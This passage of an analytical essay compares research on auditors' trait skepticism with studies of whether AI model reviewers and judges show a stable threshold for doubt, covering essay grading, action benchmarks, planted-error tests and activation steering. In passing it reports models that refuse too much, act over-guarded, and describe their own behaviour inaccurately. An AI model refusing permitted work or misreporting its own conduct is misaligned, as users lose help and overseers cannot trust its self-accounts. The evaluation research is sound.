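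In the first experiment, auditors revised their opinion after each piece of news, and those who scored high on the three evidence dimensions showed less of the bias. When auditors saw all the evidence before answering and the task was complex, those with higher trait skepticism put in more effort, which reduced the bias. These results support neutrality as a real tendency that affects judgment. They also suggest that the total score is a coarse measure, since only part of the questionnaire predicted the bias in the first experiment.

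Koch and colleagues review earlier experiments with Hurtt's scale, whose results are less encouraging. Carpenter and Reimers found no effect of scale scores on how audit managers assessed fraud risk. Popova also found no effect on students' first assessment, though the more skeptical students were more critical of later evidence. In Peytcheva's experiment, published in 2014 and presented earlier as *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Cognitive Performance in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, 78 students and 85 auditors had to pick the evidence that would properly test a manager's claim. Students with higher scores did better, but the score made no difference among practising auditors.

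Presumptive doubt may predict auditors' judgments better than neutrality does. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) asked 96 Dutch auditors to assess a manager's explanation for an odd figure in the accounts, estimate the likelihood of fraud, suggest other explanations and budget hours for further work. According to IFAC's summary, the inverted Rotter score predicted these judgments better than Hurtt's score did. Low trust was also the best predictor among the characteristics Quadackers tested in his earlier dissertation.

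Quadackers also found in his dissertation that trust rose with seniority. Partners, who run the audits, had the least skeptical scores on the scale but made the most skeptical judgments, so selecting people for low trust would have passed them over. Quadackers suggests that partners compensate for their more trusting nature. Perhaps they have learned which explanations tend to be false, in which case experience can matter more than the trait.

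#### Auditors at work

In *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*, Hardies, Janssen and colleagues (2025) asked over 600 auditors of all ranks at six firms to describe what they had done on one of their own audits. Trait skepticism was among the most important predictors of skeptical actions, along with the firm's professional orientation and the auditor's sense of accountability, motivation, and intention to behave skeptically.

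However, the auditors reported both their own skepticism and their own actions, so the study is better evidence of how they see themselves than of what they do. Someone who thinks of themselves as questioning will say so on the scale, and will probably also remember asking a lot of questions. The correlation could be substantial even if a colleague in the room would have noticed no difference in how they acted.

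The other study avoids this problem by using public records. *Audit Partner Trait Skepticism and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions* (2026) covers financially distressed companies in Belgium. Their auditors must decide whether to issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that the company may not survive. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the researchers matched the questionnaire scores of 136 audit partners to 19,200 annual decisions from 2008 to 2017. About 26% of the decisions resulted in warnings. Companies with a highly skeptical partner were 2.6 percentage points more likely to receive a warning.

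That comes to about 141 decisions per partner, so a highly skeptical partner would issue three or four more warnings in a decade than a less skeptical colleague with the same clients. The effect was larger for partners with broader industry experience and for those with more clients, who depend less on any one of them.

This is probably the best evidence that the trait has consequences outside the laboratory. But the extra warnings show good judgment only if they went to companies that were about to fail, and they may have gone to companies that recovered. Audit firms may also assign their most skeptical partners to the most doubtful clients, which would produce the same pattern if the records of financial distress miss something the firm knows.

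A similar Belgian study presented in 2016, *Does Professional Skepticism Affect Audit Quality?*, used both questionnaires and found the link mainly outside the four largest audit firms. It attributes this to the big firms' procedures, which limit the damage a trusting auditor can do. If so, an auditor's skepticism matters most where other checks are weakest.

### Telling auditors their scores

Some international audit firms began using Hurtt's scale in training after the US audit regulator complained that auditors were not skeptical enough. New staff filled in the questionnaire and learned their scores, and the firms urged low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*.

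The participants filled in the questionnaire and a week later examined two simulated problems with unpaid customer bills. Auditors often write to a client's customers to ask how much they owe. If a customer's answer doesn't match the client's books, the auditor has to work out whether the difference is a harmless matter of timing or a sign that the books are wrong. Some participants had received their questionnaire scores, some had received a prompt to be more skeptical, some had received both, and some neither.

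The full practice seemed to work. Compared with participants who received neither, those who got the firms' treatment took more skeptical actions and judged the problems more accurately. But the two ingredients did different things:

| | Skeptical actions | Accuracy of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Score feedback | more | no improvement |
| Prompt to be more skeptical | no change | better |

Score feedback made people do more checking without making them any better at telling real problems from harmless ones. It seems to have lowered their threshold for checking without changing their sensitivity, while the prompt looks more like it raised sensitivity. Extra checks cost an audit firm money and annoy its clients. A firm that had tested only the feedback and prompt together would have kept both, even though the prompt alone produced the gain in accuracy.

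In this task, the questionnaire score did not predict how skeptically people acted, yet firms were using it to tell people how skeptical they were. The feedback still changed people's behaviour. Saiewitz and colleagues conclude that the feedback may be inaccurate and may harm audit quality.

Two problems per person provide very little evidence, though. An auditor can get both right by luck, and a scale that predicted behaviour modestly well over a whole year could easily show no effect on two problems. Defenders of traits make the same argument more generally.

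### Many acts instead of one

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in the late 1970s that critics of personality traits had been wrong to test them against single acts. A single act depends on mood, tiredness, the wording of a request and many other things. A trait is a tendency over many acts, so researchers should compare a trait questionnaire with an average of many acts, in which these other influences cancel out.

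The size of the gain is easy to work out. Suppose a questionnaire has a correlation of *r*₁ with any single act, and any two acts by the same person have a correlation of ρ with each other. The questionnaire's correlation with the average of *n* acts is then

*r*ₙ = *r*₁ √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

The table takes ρ as 0.1, which is a guess, and starts from Khan and Oczkowski's two estimates.

| Acts averaged | Starting from 0.106 | Starting from 0.03 |
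|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Epstein's argument is a strong defense of the scales if the uncorrected estimate is right, because most auditing experiments record only a few judgments per person, and a correlation that looks trivial for one act would be respectable for an average of 20. The argument helps very little if the corrected estimate is right, since averaging can only magnify an existing link. The dispute over publication bias therefore matters more than it first seems to.

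Khan and Oczkowski corrected for random error in the trait questionnaires, which raised the average correlation by less than 0.02. They could not do the same for the measures of state skepticism, where Epstein would expect most of the error to be, because few studies report how reliable those measures are.

The Belgian data are a rare chance to see averaging at work, since each partner made about 141 decisions. If those decisions were independent, chance alone would give a partner's rate of warnings a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. The effect of high trait skepticism was 2.6 points. A decade of one partner's decisions is therefore still too noisy to tell whether that partner is a skeptic, even though a difference shows up across 136 partners. (The true noise is larger, as the same companies appear year after year.)

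Epstein's argument also requires ρ to be above zero. If an auditor who is doubtful about inventory is no more likely than anyone else to be doubtful about debt, averaging the two doesn't measure a general tendency to doubt. Researchers could test for this tendency without a questionnaire by giving the same auditors many different cases.

Averaging also does little for someone who cares about one decision. A firm with thousands of audits might gain from hiring people with slightly higher scores, but investors in a particular company need the auditor to be skeptical on that audit, and the correlation is still 0.11 at best for a single act.

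### When the situation decides

Another defence of traits is that strong situations hide them. If a case is full of warning signs, nearly everyone becomes suspicious, which leaves little variation for a trait to explain. For example, on a quiet audit, a trusting auditor might ask for three extra documents and a skeptical one for eight. On an audit with an obvious sign of fraud, they might ask for eleven and twelve. Their questionnaire scores would predict much of the difference in requests on the first audit and almost nothing on the second, although neither auditor has changed.

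Robinson and colleagues found something similar in an experiment that IFAC summarises. When the risk in the case increased, auditors with low trait skepticism increased their skeptical behaviour more than those with high trait skepticism. In her earlier dissertation, Robinson measured state skepticism with a separate questionnaire and found that time pressure lowered it, and that both trait and state skepticism influenced behaviour. Firms can do little to change auditors' personalities after hiring them, but they can change time pressure through the deadlines they set.

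Koch and colleagues avoided fraud cases in their experiments because the situation in such cases might outweigh trait skepticism. This may be why they found an effect where several other studies had not.

The evidence is contradictory on whether the questionnaires predict best when little seems to be wrong, as they should if strong situations hide traits. In the experiment by Quadackers, Groot and Wright, Hurtt's score predicted how auditors judged the manager's explanation at a low-risk client but predicted little at a high-risk one. But they also report that presumptive doubt mattered more at the high-risk client, as they had expected. Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee also found a stronger effect when the case had made auditors wary. In the meta-regression, correlations were about 0.07 lower in low-risk cases.

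Some auditors may need a hint of trouble before their skepticism shows, while a blatant sign may make everyone skeptical. If so, the trait would matter most when warning signs are moderate. This explanation would fit most of these results, but it would also fit almost any others. Until a study uses the same questionnaire and varies the strength of the warning signs over several levels, researchers can attribute any failed prediction to the situation.

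A study by Sargent, also in IFAC's summary, found that people with low to average skeptical traits reacted skeptically to clients' explanations as novices, less so in mid-career, and more so again as experienced managers. Those with higher skeptical traits started out less skeptical and became steadily more so. Across all ranks, the correlation between questionnaire scores and skeptical reactions could therefore be close to zero even if the trait makes a difference, because it works in opposite directions at different career stages.

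### Measuring doubt about something in particular

In *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) say they think researchers have been measuring the wrong thing, and that skepticism belongs to a person in a particular situation. They draw on a principle from the psychology of attitudes, that a disposition predicts behaviour better when both are equally specific. Agreeing with a statement as general as "learning is exciting" is therefore unlikely to predict whether an auditor will ask a particular client for one more bank statement.

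They propose to split skepticism into a mindset and an attitude, and to measure both during the audit. The mindset is a way of processing information. Researchers can observe it in whether an auditor looks for evidence against a claim, notices inconsistencies, and gives them proper weight. The attitude is towards a specific target, such as the value a company puts on its inventory. It includes the auditor's beliefs about the risk of error and feelings such as comfort with the figure or dread that the evidence is too thin. The two influence each other, since careful processing changes beliefs about risk, and a feeling that something is off leads to more careful processing.

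This split usefully separates thinking critically from demanding more evidence. Researchers often count a higher estimate of risk or a request for more evidence as skepticism, regardless of the state of the accounts. Nolder and Kadous warn that encouraging auditors to ask for more can raise the cost of an audit without making it better, as score feedback did in the training experiment. They assume that the usual problem is too little skepticism, and they leave the question of how much is best to others.

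The new measures would very likely predict behaviour better than Hurtt's scale does, partly because what they measure is so close to the behaviour itself. An auditor who has just said that the inventory figure is probably wrong, and that it makes them uneasy, will almost certainly ask for more evidence about the inventory. That response may be of little use for deciding whom to put on next year's audit of a different company.

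How useful a skepticism questionnaire is depends on how long a mindset lasts. Nolder and Kadous describe mindsets as "sticky", meaning that an auditor carries a mindset from one task to the next until some feature of a new task replaces it. If a mindset lasted for months and across clients, it would be hard to tell from a trait. If it faded within hours, firms would have to create it again for each audit, and would do better to spend their money on prompts and working conditions than on questionnaires.

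## Whether model reviewers show a disposition or a task skill

Auditing researchers relied on questionnaires partly because they could observe only a few judgments per person. An evaluator can instead run a model on many kinds of work and see directly whether its threshold stays similar. Hardly anyone has done this with planted errors, so some of the best evidence comes from related tasks, such as grading essays.

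### What a disposition predicts

If a reviewer has a disposition to doubt, its threshold for rejecting work should rank the same among reviewers across different kinds of work. A model that rejects code more readily than other models should also reject papers and company accounts more readily. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should make little difference. The threshold also shouldn't just follow ability, so two reviewers with the same sensitivity could still need different amounts of evidence. It should also predict how the reviewer judges work outside the test that has no planted errors.

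If reviewers have only task skills, how often they reject correct work will depend on how well they understand that kind of work. Their false alarms will come from particular misunderstandings, like the one about missing line items that led most of Panda's models to reject sound accounts. A model could then be strict on accounts and lenient on code, and training would help mainly with the kind of error it covered.

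General ability can be mistaken for a disposition. Stronger models will probably raise fewer false alarms on most kinds of work, so false-alarm rates can correlate across tasks even if no model has any particular tendency to doubt. An evaluator therefore has to compare thresholds rather than raw rates, and check that the correlation holds among models of similar sensitivity.

### Splitting the threshold into parts

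Suppose several models review several kinds of work, and the evaluator calculates the threshold *c* for each combination. Each value is a sum:

*c* = overall average + model + task + model-by-task + residual.

The model part is how far a model's threshold consistently lies from the average across tasks. The task part is how far all models shift on one kind of work. The model-by-task part is how strict or lenient a particular model is on a particular kind of work, and the residual is what changes when the evaluator repeats the same test. Model reviewers show a disposition if the model part is large.

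Here is an invented example with three reviewers, and two possible sets of results for papers:

| Reviewer | Code | Papers, similar order | Papers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When the order is similar, the thresholds on code and papers have a correlation of 0.99 and a covariance of 0.75. The covariance estimates the variance of the model part. The average variance within a column is 0.785, so the model part accounts for about 96% of the differences between reviewers. In the shuffled version, the correlation is −0.40 and the covariance is −0.30. A variance can't be negative, so the best estimate of the model part's variance is zero.

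Both paper columns contain the same three numbers. A benchmark of only papers would show the same spread of thresholds in either case, so we couldn't use it to tell whether the reviewers had a disposition.

The task part is zero here because every column averages zero. If all three reviewers had thresholds 0.5 lower on papers, only the task part would change, and the correlations would stay the same. This helps because *c* has no common zero across benchmarks. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because planting more blatant errors can lower *c* more for some models than for others.

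Three models are far too few in practice, because even a correlation of 0.99 across three models has a p-value of 0.07. The evaluator also needs repeated runs to separate the model-by-task interaction from the residual, and several prompt wordings to measure how much the threshold depends on the instructions.

A reliability statistic from a single run can't replace this design. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. The internal consistency of its verdicts, measured with a yes-or-no version of Cronbach's α, was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the error-free answer key. The statistic mostly reflected the answers being checked. In simulation, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers varied in quality while keeping the model's error rate fixed.

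### Twelve models grading essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes closest to fully separating a disposition from a task skill. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. The study used no planted errors and instead measured severity, meaning how far a model's average score falls below the human average. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. On a set of English essays, the models differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

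| Source of variation in the Brazilian scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | 60.2% |
| Model | 16.7% |
| Model-by-topic | 1.0% |
| Model-by-essay | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 7.8% |

Severity looks like a disposition, since the harsh models were harsh on all eight topics. It also had little to do with ability. All twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, and the harsher models did slightly better, if anything. But the topics all belong to one task, with the same exam, language and scoring guide, so the table can't show whether severity carries over to other work.

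The English essays are a better test of that, and the pattern is weaker there. Sunkavalli's published averages give a correlation of about 0.3 between the models' severity on the Brazilian and the English essays. Only eleven models graded both, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Among the four sets of English essays, the correlations between pairs of sets range from about zero to 0.9, with an average near 0.5. Without one very harsh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the average drops to about 0.3.

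Language, genre and scoring scale all differ between the Brazilian and English essays, so it is hard to say what caused the changes. The scoring guide alone can have a large effect. When the models gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Sunkavalli concludes that severity is "not a stable trait" across collections of essays.

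Rewording the scoring guide left about 52 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 43 in English.

Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Across three other version changes, severity shifted by 19 to 71 points. If severity is a trait, it therefore belongs to a particular version rather than to a product line.

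The models' severity also varied with essay quality. They scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay with a very low human score was often graded lower than it deserved. A check that avoids this problem showed the same pattern in two of the four English sets, no pattern in one, and the reverse in the other. Subtracting each model's average severity therefore only partly corrects its scores. On the Brazilian essays, it reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160.

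### Forty-four models deciding when to act

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model's threshold for acting on one task predicts its threshold on others. In their test, FlipAct, the model judges whether it is wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A "yes" means the model would act, and the threshold is how strong the case for acting must be before the model says yes half the time.

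Within FlipAct, a model's threshold behaves like a trait. When Dong and colleagues split the situations into random halves, the models' thresholds on the two halves agreed almost perfectly (reliability 0.97). Models that accepted more harmful actions also accepted more actions that merely went too far. Nearly all the cautious models they retested stayed cautious under five rewordings. Size alone didn't determine the threshold, since two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters fell on opposite sides of the neutral point.

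They then compared 18 of the models on four other benchmarks about when to act.

| Benchmark | Question for the model | Correlation of sensitivity | Correlation of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Does a listed function fit the request? | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Is there enough information to answer? | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Call a tool or reply in another way? | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Does the task need a tool? | 0.02 | 0.19 |

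Sensitivity carried over to three of the four tasks, but the threshold to one at most. Even the 0.51 falls to 0.21 when three models are excluded. These tasks are also much more alike than code review and paper review are.

The evidence against a general threshold is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. With 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as zero. FlipAct also uses a different formula for the threshold than the other benchmarks do, and the two formulas rank the models only moderately alike even when both are applied to the FlipAct answers (rank correlation 0.77).

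Some of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four models mostly answered no to these as well, so they looked cautious under one wording and eager to act under the other. A reviewer with this habit would seem lenient if asked whether a paper is flawed and strict if asked whether it is correct. Evaluators can check for this by asking both questions.

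#### Moving the threshold on purpose

Dong and colleagues also changed the threshold directly in four models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates its yes answers from its no answers. Pushing the activity along that direction produced a copy of the model that was more likely to act, and they trained the original to imitate the copy on 940 FlipAct questions. On six other benchmarks, the trained models also became more likely to act in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored, and their sensitivity hardly changed.

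This is compatible with the near-zero correlations because a change in the model part shifts a model's threshold on every task, while the existing differences between models lie mostly in the model-by-task part. Similarly, if everyone in an office drank more coffee, they would all type faster, but coffee might still explain very little of why some people type faster than others.

A stronger preference for "yes" explains part of the shift in the threshold. But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the threshold moved further than it did in models trained only to favour "yes". In one of the two models compared, that preference alone still produced at least half of the shift.

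### The same reviewers on code and on data

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Zhaohe Dong, 2026) provides evidence from actual reviewing. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for serious faults in programs that solve scientific problems and in tables of physical measurements. The faults in the programs were natural errors made by another run of Haiku, while those in the tables were planted. Each model read every item several times, and one objection in any reading counted as a rejection.

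| Correct work | Readings per item | False alarms, GPT-5.6 Terra | False alarms, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code | 8 | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Data tables | 4 | 2.9% | 47.9% |

Terra appears stricter than Haiku on code and far more lenient on data. The difference on code is partly an artefact of repeated readings. Haiku ran at temperature 0, so its readings hardly differed, while each extra reading gave Terra another chance to object. In a single reading, Terra rejected 19.8% of the correct programs, about as many as Haiku. A general disposition to be strict or lenient would still poorly explain why the two reviewers are level on code but 45 percentage points apart on data.

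Haiku's false alarms on data look more like a lack of skill than too much doubt. In at least 48 of the 67, it stated something plainly false about the file, such as the wrong number of rows. Reporting missing rows after a miscount is evidence of poor counting, not of unusual suspicion.

The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. When the task description presented the whole scientific problem, Terra rejected 68.7% of the correct programs, often because a program solved only one step of the problem. When the description asked for only that step, Terra rejected 36.0% of the same programs. On ordinary code, adding a sentence telling Terra to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised its hit rate by 31 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 21.

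### How models describe themselves

Asking a model how cautious it is would take less work than testing its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether such answers predict behaviour. Earlier studies had given models personality tests designed for people, and those tests may have failed to predict behaviour only because human traits don't suit models. Contreras wrote 300 questions about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times.

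The answers fell into five groups, each with a Cronbach's α of at least 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards. Contreras then collected 2,500 free responses to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09.

The quality closest to doubt is guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse unclear requests. People rated it more consistently than the other four qualities, so the models really did differ in it, but the correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

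The result resembles one from auditing, where skepticism scales are consistent but barely predict conduct. It doesn't rule out dispositions in models, because a model could behave consistently and still describe itself badly. It also concerns how models answer users, not how they review work. Still, an evaluator shouldn't accept a model's own account of how skeptical it is. Using another model to confirm that account is risky, because on one of the five qualities, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by models and only 0.18 with ratings by people.

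Some questions asked directly about a tendency, and others described a situation and offered four responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of question were unrelated.

### Whether training carries over

If doubt is a general disposition, training a reviewer on planted errors should make it better at finding natural errors and errors in other material. OpenAI reported an early success in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Its model CriticGPT, trained on code with inserted bugs, caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each task. On code with natural errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This is encouraging, but people can prefer a critique for many reasons, so the result doesn't measure what share of the natural errors the model caught.

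*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* provides a more direct comparison. The researchers trained small models to announce a mistake whenever a planted error appeared in their reasoning, then tested them on natural errors made by a copy trained only on correct reasoning.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
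| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the multiplication task, the planted errors closely resembled the natural ones, so unfamiliar kinds of error can't explain the drop there. Context probably matters more, because a planted error can appear anywhere, including where the model would never go wrong, while a natural error appears where a similar model treats the wrong step as plausible. Even in the best case in the table, the trained model often failed to fix errors it had detected, correcting 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones.

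These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were effectively checking their own work, so a large reviewer reading someone else's work might do much better. But when Tu and colleagues trained a larger model on errors planted in papers, it also did very badly on another team's planted errors, as the section on planting described.

There is some sign of transfer within code. *CIVER* (2026) trains a separate model to judge whether a reviewer's complaint about a program is reliable, partly by checking whether the complaint still applies after the supposed fault is repaired. The system distinguished defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, and the paper reports that it also works on software projects it was not trained on. This transfer is only between software projects, and the method does not change the reviewer itself.

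In FlipAct, training on correct answers raised the four models' accuracy on new questions from the benchmark by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks. The threshold shift from the separate training described above, in which each model imitated a copy that was readier to act, did carry over. If reviewers behave the same way, training that makes a model readier to reject could affect its verdicts on all kinds of work, while any gain in skill would be limited to the kind of error in the training data. A developer who tested the reviewer only on flawed work would see hit rates rise everywhere and might well conclude that the skill had spread.

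### An internal signal for errors

A general disposition might also show up inside a model, as a signal that is active whenever the model doubts something. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such a signal in four open models by planting errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in their reasoning about school mathematics problems. In 55–78% of cases, three of the models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer. The researchers took the average difference in internal activity between these silent recoveries and ordinary correct runs, and called it the critique vector.

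Adding this vector to a model's activity helped the model find errors in other solutions. On ProcessBench, the share of errors located rose by about five percentage points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which includes logic puzzles and word sorting, the share rose from 52% to 56% for Qwen3-4B. Subtracting the vector generally had the opposite effect. Since the vector came from school arithmetic but also worked on other tasks, the models seem to use some of the same mechanisms across different kinds of reasoning.

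It is less clear whether the vector makes a model better at finding errors or just more suspicious. Adding it to Qwen3-4B also made the model somewhat worse at accepting correct solutions, as a lower threshold for reporting errors would. When Phan and colleagues translated the vector into words, they got "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly", which fit either explanation. Where a model located more errors and accepted as many correct solutions as before, its sensitivity must have improved.

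The signal may also relate more to planted errors than to natural ones. After a planted slip, the largest model recovered silently in 74% of cases. On unaltered problems, its own reasoning went wrong 5.5% of the time, and it recovered in only about one in eleven of those cases. Natural errors tend to occur on harder problems, so some gap is expected, but this one is very wide. The experiments also cover only step-by-step reasoning, and even there the vector helped less on hard competition problems. They don't show that a model uses the same signal to doubt a contract or a set of accounts.

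### A trait, a setup or a bundle of skills

The idea that the threshold is a trait of the model has the weakest support, but it remains possible. The four threshold correlations in FlipAct average 0.17, so a model's threshold on one task would account for about 3% of the variation in thresholds on another. Epstein's argument for averaging many acts applies here too. By the formula in the section on auditing, a model's average threshold on ten tasks would correlate at about 0.34 with its threshold on an eleventh. That might be useful for choosing among models, but the chosen model would still need to be tested on the eleventh task.

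The view that reviewing is a bundle of task skills explains why Haiku miscounted rows and why training on planted errors worked poorly. It doesn't explain why one model's threshold moves when only the wording changes, why training a threshold on questions about humidifiers also shifts answers about recipes and planning, or why models with about the same accuracy differ greatly in severity.

The evidence best fits the view that a threshold belongs to a particular combination of model, instructions and kind of work. The threshold is very stable while all three stay fixed, as the split halves in FlipAct show, but it can move a long way when one changes, as it did with the assigned roles and accounts of supposed checks described earlier. Letting a model reason before it answered also moved the FlipAct threshold by about one unit, on a scale from −3 to 3, in four of the Qwen models. However, this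 view fits the evidence partly because it rules out very little. It would be much less plausible if a test of 30 models on five kinds of planted errors found that their thresholds kept nearly the same order throughout.

If model reviewers show a disposition, a threshold measured in a benchmark should carry over to real use. No study described here tests this last prediction. A company could test it by comparing a reviewer's false-alarm rate on planted-error tests with how often the company's developers dismiss that reviewer's objections at work.

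### Where the comparison with auditors fails

The comparison with auditors holds for questionnaires, and the advice to measure doubt about something in particular also seems right for both.

But much of the uncertainty about auditors comes from limits that don't apply to models. An auditor remembers the previous case, gets tired and may guess the purpose of the experiment. An evaluator can give a model the same case a hundred times, changing one word each time, and the model won't remember earlier attempts. Sunkavalli's 110,571 model calls cost about $460, which is probably less than an audit partner charges for a day. Researchers have argued for years about whether strong situations hide auditors' traits, partly because they can't put the same auditor through every version of a case, as they could with a model in an afternoon.

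Models are worse subjects in other respects. They are far fewer than auditors, and models from one company share much of their training, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated people. A new version can also change a model's threshold overnight, whereas an auditor is the same person next year. A firm with 100 auditors has a mix of trusting and doubtful people who can offset each other's errors. If it replaces them with 100 copies of one model, every copy will have the same threshold, and if that threshold is badly placed, every review will suffer.

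A test that separates skeptical auditors from trusting ones may also be a poor test for models, because people and models can find different cases hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of 17 open models. They called a case hard for a group if its ratings were far from what the summary's overall quality and each rater's severity would predict. Experts and the larger models agreed fairly well on which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which cases were hard (0.09). With all the raters included, checking a summary against its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging whether a summary was coherent was harder for people. Hurtt's planted inconsistencies were difficult enough to show differences between auditors,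 but a model might easily find all of them, or miss ones that any trainee would notice.
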